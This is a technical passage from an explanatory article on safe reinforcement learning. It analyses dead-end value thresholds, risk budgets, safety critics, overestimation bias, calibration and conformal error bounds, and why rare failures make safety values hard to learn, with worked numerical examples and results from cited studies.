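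With infinitely many states, there may be no gap between −1 and the values above it. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the only action succeeds with probability x. The value is x − 1, which is above −1 for every positive x but comes as close to −1 as we like. The guarantee for a fixed threshold therefore needs an extra assumption when states are continuous, although Fatemi and colleagues write that their results extend easily to this case if integrals replace the sums. This matters for their hospital work, which describes each patient's state by 64 continuous numbers.

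Even where a gap exists, nobody knows its size in advance, because calculating Δ requires the exact values that the agent is trying to learn. With exact values, an agent could check whether a value equals −1. The gap matters when the values are estimates, because a threshold in the middle of it still separates the two groups if every estimate is off by less than half the gap. For the coin flips, this means an error below half a millionth.

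A threshold inside the gap also protects the agent only from actions that are certain to lead to a dead-end. If the problem contains an action with a 99% chance of leading to one, the threshold allows it. A higher threshold removes such actions too, but somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the theorem provides no basis for that decision.

### The thresholds in LifeGate

Fatemi and colleagues tried thresholds in LifeGate, where they knew which cells were dead-ends. They stopped the Q-learning before it had fully converged, so the values contained some errors. Thresholds of −0.7 for V_D and 0.7 for the rescue value V_R marked the boundary of the dead-end area correctly for most cells. But the thresholds missed some dead-end cells in the area's top row, and the rescue value gave a false alarm in the top right corner. Fatemi and colleagues attribute both mistakes to the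 unfinished training. They suggest a second threshold of −0.2 as an early warning.

A simplified version of the game shows why these numbers are reasonable. Suppose the agent is in a long open corridor with the dead-end area on its right, and always chooses "left". The drift moves it right with probability 0.4, and otherwise it moves left. The standard random-walk formula gives an agent d cells away a probability of (0.4 / 0.6)^d of ever entering the area.

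| Distance from the dead-end area | V_D∗ | Below −0.7 | Below −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | −1 | yes | yes |
| 1 cell | −0.67 | no | yes |
| 2 cells | −0.44 | no | yes |
| 3 cells | −0.30 | no | yes |
| 4 cells | −0.198 | no | no |

In this corridor, a threshold of −0.7 lies inside the gap, and a threshold of −0.2 gives a warning from three cells away. Walls and gates change the exact values on the real map.

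The rescue threshold is much looser than the threshold on V_D. If every episode ends at a gate, V_R equals 1 + V_D, so a rescue value of 0.7 corresponds to a V_D of −0.3. Any cell with an exact V_D below −0.7 therefore also passes the rescue test, so this test can only help when the two learned values don't satisfy that equation.

Fatemi and colleagues could check the −0.7 threshold against known right answers. In intensive care the right answers aren't known, so they had to judge each threshold by how well it separated patients who survived from those who died.

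### Permitted risks add up

Suppose a state has two actions. "Exit" always ends the episode in success. "Gamble" fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. Since the agent can exit safely after surviving a gamble, Q_D∗ for "gamble" is −0.1. This value is the same on every visit, so a threshold of −0.1 always allows the action. An agent that gambles twenty times fails with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

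The task reward can make this behaviour attractive. If each successful gamble earns 1 and exiting earns 5, an agent that never exits earns 9 on average before it fails. The policy with the highest undiscounted reward among those that obey the threshold is therefore certain to fail.

A threshold that forbids every action with a risk −Q_D∗ above ε guarantees that each permitted action has a chance of at most ε of leading immediately to a dead-end or to failure. Over n permitted actions, the total chance of reaching either is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the gambling agent reaches this bound. To keep the total below 5% over 100 steps, a designer who relied on this bound would need to set ε to about 0.0005.

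No limit is small enough to keep a machine safe if it runs forever. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at every step, whatever it does, it will eventually fall with probability one. Every state is then a dead-end, and Q_D∗ is −1 everywhere. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state unless some controller can make the system almost surely safe. When it is zero everywhere, it can't be used to show that a steady robot is safer than one that is toppling over. The filter values in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead give a lower bound on the expected time to failure.

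### Carrying a risk budget

One way to limit the total risk is to cap the sum of the risks that the agent's actions add over an episode. Compared with the safest action in state s, action a adds a risk of V_D∗(s) − Q_D∗(s, a). The agent may take any action that keeps the sum at or below a fixed limit B. The safest action adds no risk, so it is always allowed. The agent's total probability of failure is then at most −V_D∗(s₀) + B, where s₀ is the starting state.

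To see why, let W be the smallest probability of failure from the agent's current position. W is −V_D∗(s) in an ordinary state, 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. If the agent takes action a, the average of W after the step is −Q_D∗(s, a), which exceeds the old W by exactly the charge. So W can rise on average by no more than B over the whole episode. The probability that the agent has failed can't exceed the average of W, because W is 1 after every failure and never negative.

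With a budget of 0.2, the agent in the example can gamble twice, since each gamble uses 0.1 of the budget, and must then exit. It fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

The state has to include the remaining budget, because the permitted actions now depend on it. This gives the agent more to learn. The guarantee also requires exact values, and a small error in the amount deducted for an action is added again each time the agent takes that action.

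### Testing the policy's own failure value

The gambling problem arises because Q_D∗ is defined for an agent that plays safely after the current action. A designer can instead apply the threshold to Q_D^π, where π is the policy the agent follows, including the effect of the filter. If every action π uses in a state has a risk −Q_D^π of at most ε, then the probability that π fails at any point in the rest of the episode is also at most ε, because it is an average of these risks.

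However, the rule is circular, since the filter depends on the policy's values, which depend on the filter. Suppose the agent gambles or exits with equal probability. Its probability of failure f satisfies f = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9f), so f is about 0.09. The risk of gambling once and then continuing in the same way is 0.1 + 0.9f, or about 0.18, so a limit of 0.15 forbids "gamble". But once the filter removes that action, the agent always exits on later visits, so the risk of one gamble falls to 0.1 and the same limit allows it. If the agent then returns to gambling half the time, the risk rises to 0.18 and the limit forbids the action again.

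The designer can avoid this circularity by evaluating the policy before filtering. Removing a policy's riskiest actions can't make it fail more often, so the filtered policy's risk is no higher than the risk the filter tested. In the example, the tested risk is 0.18, the filter removes "gamble", and the agent never fails. However, the filter may forbid actions that would be acceptable once the agent behaves better.

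*Learning to be Safe* contains both versions. Its proof is about the filtered policy, but its program draws the next actions from the unfiltered one when calculating the critic's training targets. The paper presents this as a practical fix for a critic that starts out too pessimistic and rejects most safe actions.

### Safety critics in practice

In robotics, a *safety critic* is a network that estimates the risk of an action, usually under the agent's current policy. In *Learning to be Safe*, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a limit and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The agent first trains on an easier task where failures are tolerable, then reuses the critic on a harder one.

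The method did reduce failures. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5% of episodes while learning to walk at 0.4, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with two lava pits, raising the limit led the agent to take a riskier route. It went the long way round at 0.05 and straight between the pits at 0.2.

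The proof in *Learning to be Safe* assumes an exact critic, suitable training data and a safe action in every safe state, and it covers only the discounted probability of failure. With the default limit of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps counts as a risk of only 0.08, which is within the limit. Walking episodes last up to 500 steps, so the limit does not guarantee that at most one episode in ten will fail.

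*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the threshold-based switch between a task policy and a recovery policy that Zhang and colleagues later adopted. Recovery RL pretrains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. The method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a surgical robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either the agent was already in a dead-end or the recovery policy wasn't good enough to prevent the violation.

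A third method tightens the threshold when the agent has recently failed too often. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate risk and set the limit at

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the failure rate that the designer will accept. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.0002. If the recent rate rises above χ, the limit becomes negative, no action passes, and the agent takes the least risky one it can find. This resembles a risk budget, but it depends on failures in the previous round of training instead of the risks taken so far in the current episode. The method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier ones. Even with χ = 0, there were still quite a few failures early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the critic.

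Researchers still build critics that learn from what the acting policy does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train one to predict whether a walking robot will stay up for a fixed number of further steps, using labels from simulated runs. The critic reduced catastrophic failures under disturbances and on changed terrain. The labels don't include later falls, so the critic can miss a dead-end that takes longer to end in a fall.

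### Evaluating the safest policy instead

Zhang and colleagues' critic evaluates only the recovery policy, so its values approximate a discounted version of Q_D∗. They say that Recovery RL's critic evaluates the task policy, but Thananjeyan and colleagues describe it as evaluating the task and recovery policies combined. The learner-driver objection applies either way, because an unskilled task policy also makes the combination riskier.

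The guarantee assumes that the problem has no randomness and that every dead-end leads to failure within H steps. The penalty for a dead-end then arrives no later than the H-th step, so its discounted value is −γ^(H−1) or lower. From every other ordinary state, the safest policy never fails, so the value is 0. A threshold at −γ^(H−1) therefore separates the two kinds of state. An action that leads into a dead-end comes one step earlier, so its value can be as high as −γ^H, and the theorem sets the threshold for actions there. With γ = 0.99 and H = 50, the thresholds are −0.611 for states and −0.605 for actions. An agent that starts outside the dead-ends and takes only actions with values above the second threshold never enters one.

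Neither assumption holds in LifeGate, where moves are random and a fall has no maximum length. When moves are random, an action that fails immediately with probability 0.6 and is otherwise safe has a value of −0.6. This is above the limit of −0.605, so the threshold allows the action.

This method can restrict exploration less because no policy is safer than the safest one, so Q_D∗ is at least as high as Q_D^π for every action. At the same threshold, any action that passes the test under the task policy also passes under the safest policy, and others may pass as well. These extra actions do no harm in an environment without randomness, because the recovery policy can always take over in time. When there is randomness, they include the repeated gamble, which a test of the agent's own failure value can forbid.

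*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports using a permissive filter when failure must never occur. It proves that if the filter corrects only unsafe actions, the best policy trained and used with it performs as well in the long run as the best policy that always stays safe.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on five simulated navigation tasks, in which an agent had to reach a target and entering a hazardous area ended the episode. The recorded data consisted of two million transitions, half from an ordinary learning agent and half from random actions. They adjusted the threshold for each method to make the methods similarly safe, and they kept their own threshold small to allow for uncertainty. Each cell of the table gives the result for Recovery RL first and for their method second.

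| Task | Average reward | Violations in training | Violation rate in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 / 2.9 | 311 / 119 | 3.8% / 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 / 20.8 | 92 / 86 | 0% / 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 / 14.1 | 408 / 236 | 7.8% / 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 / 15.4 | 1,006 / 786 | 4.3% / 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 546 / 706 | 22% / 4.8% |

The gain in reward is large in three tasks, which is consistent with the argument about exploration. The safety results are mixed. The new method had more violations than Recovery RL in testing on DynamicEnv and CarGoal1, and more in training on DoggoGoal1. An agent that ignored safety had between 1,642 and 31,450 violations in training, far more than either method. But the theorem rules out any violations, and the new method had some in every task in this comparison.

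Because the critic doesn't depend on the task policy, Zhang and colleagues could also add it to an agent already trained without regard for safety. In PointGoal1, this reduced the agent's violation rate from 75% to 0 in 500 test episodes, while its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. The recovery policy acted on 28% of the steps. With Recovery RL's critic and recovery policy, the same agent had a violation rate of 12% and a reward of 5.5, and the recovery policy acted on 55% of the steps.

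*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, also evaluates the safest policy in a setting without randomness. It measures harm by a number that is positive when any part of a robot enters a protected area and negative or zero otherwise. The critic estimates the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes a given action and then does all it can to limit the harm. Zero is therefore the natural threshold, and nobody has to guess the size of a gap. If the estimates for all actions are above zero, the filter favours the action with the least predicted harm.

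Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. While walking near protected areas, the robot stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs with the filter, compared with 80.37% without it, and kept 97% of its task reward. When it was pushed at the start, it stayed out in 85.45% of runs with the filter and 21.53% without it, and it learned to fall away from the protected area if it couldn't keep its balance. The researchers say the controller has no formal guarantee, because it uses a discount, gives safety only a finite weight in training the filter, and relies on learned values that contain errors.

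## How do errors in the learned values affect the guarantee?

The guarantee from the security cap, π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D∗(s, a), holds when the values are exact. A learning agent has only estimates, and the cap is too loose wherever an estimate is too high. Fatemi and colleagues proved in 2021 that estimates can still enforce the security condition if the estimates meet three assumptions.

### Proposition 1

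The result, their Proposition 1, uses the Bellman optimality operator, T∗, which puts the current estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to compute new ones. It assumes that

- every action in a dead-end has a value of exactly −1,
- in every other state, Q_D(s, a) ≤ (T∗Q_D)(s, a), and
- no value is positive.

Any policy with π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a) then satisfies the security condition. The proof splits T∗Q_D by the kind of next state. Dead-ends contribute exactly −P_D, failure states contribute −F_D, and no other state contributes a positive amount. So Q_D ≤ −P_D − F_D, and therefore 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − P_D − F_D, the limit the condition sets.

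The ban on positive values matters because they could offset the negative values of dead-ends. If an action led to a dead-end half the time and otherwise to a state with a learned value of +1, the Bellman inequality would allow the action a value of 0, and so a cap of 1.

Together, the assumptions also imply that Q_D ≤ Q_D∗ everywhere. The inequality holds at dead-ends too, since both sides are −1 there. T∗ preserves order, meaning that higher values going in never produce lower values coming out, so applying it repeatedly gives

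Q_D ≤ T∗Q_D ≤ T∗T∗Q_D ≤ …

Since Q_D ≤ 0, the result after n applications is no higher than if the table had started at 0. If the table starts at 0, its values after n applications are the negative of the smallest probability of failing within n steps. In a finite problem, these values fall to Q_D∗ as n grows, so Q_D can't be above Q_D∗.

The proposition therefore applies only to values that never understate danger. A table that assigns −1 to every action meets this condition, but all its caps are 0, so no policy can satisfy them and the secure random walk would choose actions uniformly.

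### Why learning tends to understate danger

Q-learning updates each value towards the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose a state has two actions whose exact values are both −0.5, and each estimate has an independent error of +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. The higher estimate is −0.3 unless both errors are negative, which happens one time in four and makes it −0.7. Its average is therefore 0.75 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × (−0.7) = −0.4, which is above the exact value of −0.5 even though each estimate is right on average.

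Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, quote a formula for this bias. With no discount, if m actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −e and e, the highest estimate is too high by e(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For e = 0.2, that is 0.07 with two actions and 0.18 with the 25 treatments in the hospital work. They also prove that, wherever the errors come from, the highest estimate must be too high if the estimates for equally good actions are right on average but not all correct.

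In an ordinary task, errors in the learned values may do no harm. If every value is too high by the same amount, the best action is still the best. But caps and thresholds depend on the numbers themselves. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) likewise argues that, in methods that learn a reward and a safety cost separately, a reward estimate only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate that is too low can make a policy unsafe.

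In such methods, the agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a negative reward, so the bias makes the cost look too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared learned costs with averages over 1,000 episodes. It found that two standard methods consistently underestimated the cost during training, and identified this as a key reason why agents break their safety limits. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) found the same bias early in training on navigation tasks where costs are rare, and concluded that it was a bigger obstacle there than the way the agent explored. The signal for Q_D is also rare, with at most one nonzero reward per episode.

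Fatemi and colleagues suggest clipping the estimates to the range from −1 to 0, which ensures that none is positive. But the exact value of a dead-end is −1, the bottom of that range, so any error that remains makes the dead-end look safer than it is, and no underestimates can offset it.

The rescue network doesn't reliably reveal this error, because Q-learning overestimates Q_R too, which makes success look too likely. Suppose the exact values are −0.5 for Q_D and 0.5 for Q_R, and both estimates are too high by 0.1. The networks then give −0.4 and 0.6, which still agree, since 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

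### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

A table that starts at 0 immediately violates the assumption about dead-ends, as well as the Bellman inequality for any action that can lead straight to failure. If the agent could update every entry exactly, the values would fall towards Q_D∗ from above, so the agent would underestimate danger until they converged.

Both tables in LifeGate started at 0, which is optimistic for Q_D and pessimistic for Q_R. This explains why V_D erred by missing dead-end cells and V_R erred by raising a false alarm.

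A table whose values all start at −1 meets all three assumptions. Exact updates preserve them, but updates from single outcomes may not. For example, if an action fails or succeeds with equal probability and the step size is 0.5, two successes in a row raise its value from −1 to −0.25, which is above the exact value of −0.5.

Starting every value at −1 makes the table secure before any training, but it also marks every untried action as fatal. Fatemi and colleagues argue that, with this start, learning what to avoid is an exponentially smaller problem than learning the best policy, because only the values of certainly fatal treatments have to be exact. That is true of security alone, but a treatment can be permitted only after training has shown that it can lead to survival.

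### How much protection is lost?

Suppose the agent has learned its dead-ends only to −(1 − ε) instead of −1, and the other two assumptions hold. Fatemi and colleagues show that the guarantee for an action with a one-step risk of at least λ weakens from π ≤ 1 − λ to

π ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)λ.

If an action carries an 80% risk, an error of ε = 0.25 raises the limit on how often the agent may take it from 20% to 40%. The error affects only the part of the risk that comes from dead-ends, so if the 80% is all immediate failure, the limit is still 20%.

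| Learned value of dead-ends | Limit if a dead-end has probability 0.8 | Limit if a dead-end is certain |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| −0.75 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last column matters most in long tasks. On the two-action bridge, suppose "forward" has a cap of 1 and "off" has a cap of 0.05. The secure random walk steps off with probability 0.05 / 1.05 in each cell, so it crosses 25 cells in only 30% of attempts. If the cap on "off" is 0.25, it succeeds about once in 265 attempts.

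Errors of this size can build up from much smaller ones. If each update leaves a value 0.01 too high, a state one step from certain failure has a value of −0.99, a state two steps away has −0.98, and a state 25 steps away has −0.75. No discount shrinks the error as it propagates back, so dead-ends look safer the further they are from failure.

A fixed threshold tolerates moderate errors better. With a threshold of −0.7, the program still flags a dead-end that it values at −0.75 but misses one that it values at −0.65. An agent that relies on the threshold then has no limit on how often it can enter the missed dead-end.

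### Correcting for a known error

If we knew that no estimate was more than η above its exact value, we could subtract η from all of them. Since Q_D − η ≤ Q_D∗, the cap

π(s, a) ≤ max( 0, 1 + Q_D(s, a) − η )

enforces the security condition. To forbid every action with an exact value below δ_D, the agent should likewise forbid every action with a learned value below δ_D + η.

The correction makes the caps harder to obey. In the earlier three-action example, the exact caps are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. With η = 0.2 and estimates that happen to be exact, they fall to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1, so a policy can still obey them. With η = 0.25, they add up to only 0.95, and no policy can obey them because its probabilities must add up to 1.

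Such a bound is seldom available, because it has to hold for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Checking that the values have stopped changing doesn't provide one either, because the values of a slow dead-end barely change between sweeps even when they are far from −1.

Records of outcomes also can't settle whether the learned values are accurate, though they reveal excessive pessimism more easily than excessive optimism. −Q_D∗ is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve, so if the network gives a group of patients a value of −0.7 and only 40% of them die, the value must be too pessimistic. If it gives them −0.2 and 60% die, the value may be too optimistic, or the doctors may have chosen poor treatments.

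Adding the same amount of caution everywhere during training can also backfire. Gao and colleagues reduced violations by adding an extra cost near states where the agent had previously been unsafe, and adjusting it as the estimates improved. With a fixed extra cost instead, the agent did worse at its task, and a cost of 5 led to more violations than a cost of 3.

### Double Q-learning and ensembles

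Double Q-learning addresses the cause of the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best next action and the other to supply its value. In the example with two actions worth −0.5, the errors that influence the choice are then independent of the error in the value, so the average estimate is −0.5 instead of −0.4.

If the actions differ in value, double Q-learning underestimates the maximum on average because it sometimes chooses the wrong action. With exact values of −0.2 and −0.5 and the same errors of ±0.2, it chooses the worse action a quarter of the time. Its estimate therefore averages −0.275, whereas the ordinary maximum averages −0.175. The exact answer is −0.2, so double Q-learning has the larger average error here, but its error is an underestimate, which keeps the cap valid.

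Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that, with independent errors, the average state values settle on the true values of some policy, though not always the best one. This suits Proposition 1, because the true values of any policy satisfy the Bellman inequality, and every policy has value −1 in a dead-end. But the individual estimates still vary around these averages, and some will be too high.

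The errors of deep networks are rarely independent. Fatemi and colleagues trained their networks with Double DQN, in which the second network is only an older copy of the first. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of estimates on top of shared layers reduced the overestimation in 42 games. Two fully separate networks often underestimated instead. They scored somewhat lower than the shared design but would suit a safety cap better.

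An ensemble is a set of networks trained to estimate the same quantity, and their estimates can be combined cautiously. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four cost estimates, which for Q_D would mean taking the lowest value. If each network's value is too high half the time, independently of the others, the lowest is too high only one time in 16, because all four must be too high at once. The paper calls its use of the highest cost estimate a heuristic, and it gives no guarantee. *Don't Trade Off Safety* instead adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the ensemble's cost estimates to their average.

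Both approaches assume that the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong. Li and colleagues trained several networks to predict the distribution of costs, and the networks' bias approached zero during training in the navigation tasks. But the researchers warn that networks trained together may become too similar on unfamiliar inputs. If the training data lacks some kind of failure, all the networks may fail to predict it.

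### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases with a predicted risk of 0.3 end in failure. *EigenSafe* notes that typical safety critics are not trained to be calibrated. A common way to correct their predictions is isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from predicted to observed risk. If 35% of the cases with a prediction of 0.2 failed, the curve replaces 0.2 with 0.35. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tested isotonic regression and similar methods on simulated vehicles and a balancing task controlled from camera images, and found that they consistently reduced overconfidence.

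Predicted risks can be far off before calibration. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) used 50 spills to calibrate two controllers for a robot that pours rice. To allow no more than about 12% of the actions that lead to a spill, one controller had to reject actions with a predicted risk of 0.24 or more, while the other had to reject those with a predicted risk of 0.02 or more.

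Calibration can't turn a faulty Q_D into Q_D∗, because the observed frequencies depend on what the agent or the doctors did next. In the earlier example, where most patients got the wrong drug, calibration would replace a correct value of −0.2 with −0.6. The cap is still safe, but the value no longer distinguishes patients who can't be saved from patients who got the wrong drug.

Calibrated values can also fail to identify a fatal action. Suppose 100 actions all have a value of −0.3, but 30 are certain to fail and 70 are safe. The values are calibrated, but each fatal action has a cap of 0.7 instead of 0.

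### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction estimates an error bound from examples that the network hasn't trained on. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it to learned safety margins. They run the learned safe policy from a sample of states and record how far each learned value exceeds the value the policy achieved, counting 0 if it doesn't. With 99 states and a permitted error rate of 5%, the error bound is the 95th smallest of these numbers. Subtracting it from the learned value in a new state gives a lower bound on what the policy will achieve there, and this lower bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) and *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) shift their learned values in the same way.

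This is a practical substitute for η, but it doesn't carry over directly to problems with randomness, because a single run from a state gives a return of 0 or −1, not a probability. Suppose every state has a risk of 0.3 and the network correctly gives −0.3. In 30% of the runs, the learned value exceeds the return by 0.7, so the correction is 0.7 and every cap falls to 0. With a simulator, the designer could run the policy many times from each state and use the failure rate instead, but hospital records don't allow this because they contain only one course of treatment per patient.

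The 95% is also an average over states. If 2% of states are dead-ends, the bound could be wrong in every one of them and still meet its target. The guarantee requires new states to be exchangeable with the sample, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. A filter that acts on the corrected values changes which states the agent visits, so Tabbara and colleagues add a second test on complete runs of the final controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update breaks exchangeability, and widens its bound according to how much the policy has changed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which calibrates failure alarms for robots, found that its guarantees held only empirically on unseen tasks.

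*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) avoids the need for exchangeability by adjusting the correction while the agent acts. After each step, the safety filter compares the value it predicted with a new estimate from the next state, and becomes more cautious if its predictions have been too high too often. In two simulated driving and navigation tasks, the filter led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

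The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call "soft", limits only the long-run share of steps on which the bound is wrong. A 5% error rate allows about 50 errors in 1,000 steps, and one of them may take the agent into a dead-end. The filter also checks the network's estimates against the network's own later estimates. If the network gives a whole region of dead-ends values close to those of safe states, successive estimates agree, and nothing makes the filter stricter until the agent is close to failure.

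## What must the training data contain?

Q-learning changes the value of an action only when the agent takes that action, so an untried action keeps its starting value. Standard convergence proofs therefore assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, as *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015) notes.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's convergence theorem for task values requires infinitely many visits only to states outside the dead-ends. They then apply the same theorem to Q_D, but learning Q_D also requires visits to the dead-ends. A dead-end's exact Q_D is −1 and its estimate starts at 0, so the agent can learn the value only by entering the dead-end and failing, usually many times.

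On the two-action bridge, the secure random walk keeps falling, but more and more rarely. With a step size of 0.5, each fall from a cell eventually halves the cap on the probability of stepping off there. After ten halvings the agent steps off about once in 1,000 visits, and after twenty about once in a million. In theory the falls never stop, so the values still converge.

*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) gives explicit convergence rates for an agent whose policy changes as it learns. It assumes that some policy, which the agent need never use, can get from any state to any other. A dead-end breaks this assumption unless the agent starts again after failing, which happens automatically in a video game but not when a robot breaks.

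### Mistakes that the agent can't correct

The security condition conflicts with coverage when a learned value is wrong. If an action's learned value is −1, its probability is capped at 0, so the agent stops taking it. If the action is safe, the agent gets no further evidence about it and the mistake is permanent.

One early failure can make the secure random walk stop taking an action that usually succeeds. Suppose an action fails at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise succeeds, and the agent sets its value to the average of the outcomes so far. (This is Q-learning with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which meet the usual conditions for convergence.) If the first try fails, the average is −1 and the cap is 0. As long as another action in the state has a cap above 0, the walk never takes the failed action again. It loses one in ten such actions this way, even though their exact value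 is −0.1.

With a constant step size of 0.5, the value never quite reaches −1, so the caps leave some chance of recovery, but a fixed threshold leaves none. If the threshold is −0.7, two failures in a row push the value to −0.75 or lower, and the agent drops the action for good. An action that succeeds nine times in ten takes 110 tries on average to fail twice in a row, so an agent that runs for long enough is certain to drop it.

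Zhang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in existing safe-learning methods, where the agent can't correct a biased safety estimate without violating safety.

### How many failures, and how many tries?

Caps from a table that starts at 0 give no protection against a danger before the first failure it causes. If a game has a pit and a separate trap, the table still contains zeros for the trap after a hundred falls into the pit. A neural network may generalise from one to the other, but only if it represents them similarly.

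Rare failures take many tries to find. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one with 95% confidence, the agent needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p), or about 3/p.

| Probability of failure | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

These figures are for one action in one state. With 100 states and 25 actions in each, trying every action 2,995 times takes about 7.5 million tries. One failure is barely enough to show that the danger exists. To estimate its probability to within about 20%, the agent needs roughly 100 failures, or about 100,000 tries if p = 0.001.

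A constant step size causes another problem. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.001, a failure moves the value from near 0 to about −0.1, a hundred times the exact risk. After 44 successes, the value is back above −0.001. Failures come about 1,000 tries apart, so the table understates the danger about 96% of the time, no matter how long training lasts.

Even a risk of 0.001 matters in a long task, because small risks add up.

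### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

The figures above depend on p, which the agent doesn't know. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this is a basic obstacle for objectives with no time limit. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes conditions on a whole sequence of states, such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never reach a failure state". The second is the objective behind Q_D, because 1 + Q_D∗ is the highest achievable probability of never reaching a failure state.

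Their standard for learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses an accuracy ε and an error rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of meeting the objective is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must be enough for every environment of that size. They proved that an algorithm can do this only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of every sequence determine whether it meets the objective.

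Two small environments show why. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, each of which usually leaves it there. In one environment, action 1 leads to success with probability p and action 2 leads to failure with probability p. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to succeed eventually, and one that always takes the wrong action is certain to fail.

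Until the agent has seen one of these exits, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of seeing one in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 samples and p = 0.00001, that is 1%. For any N fixed in advance, there is a p small enough to make the samples almost useless. The resulting lower bound is

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. It holds even if the agent can choose any state and action to sample, as in a simulator.

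In this example, the exact value of Q_D is 0 for the right action and −p for the wrong one, since the agent can switch to the right action afterwards. A table of zeros is therefore off by at most p, but it gives no reason to prefer the right action, and an agent that keeps choosing the wrong one is certain to fail.

A small change to the example makes the values hard to learn too. Suppose the state has only one action, which usually leaves the agent where it is and takes the exit with probability p. The exit leads to success in one environment, where Q_D∗ is 0, and to failure in the other, where Q_D∗ is −1. No fixed number of samples guarantees an estimate within 0.4 of the correct value, because p may be so small that the samples are unlikely to include an exit.

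*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proves that no such algorithm exists for safety objectives, and notes that a modified proof shows the same for objectives of reaching a goal.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

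This is consistent with the convergence of Q-learning, which guarantees the right values in the limit but doesn't bound how long they take to reach. The obstacle also disappears if the designer knows a little more. With a time limit of H steps, the chance of leaving the state at all is at most Hp, so an exit too rare to find has little effect on the values. A discount has a similar effect. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, the agent can calculate how many samples it needs. Leaving out the discount makes −Q_D a probability of failure at any time, but it also rules out a fixed sample size.

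### Is learning what to avoid an easier problem?

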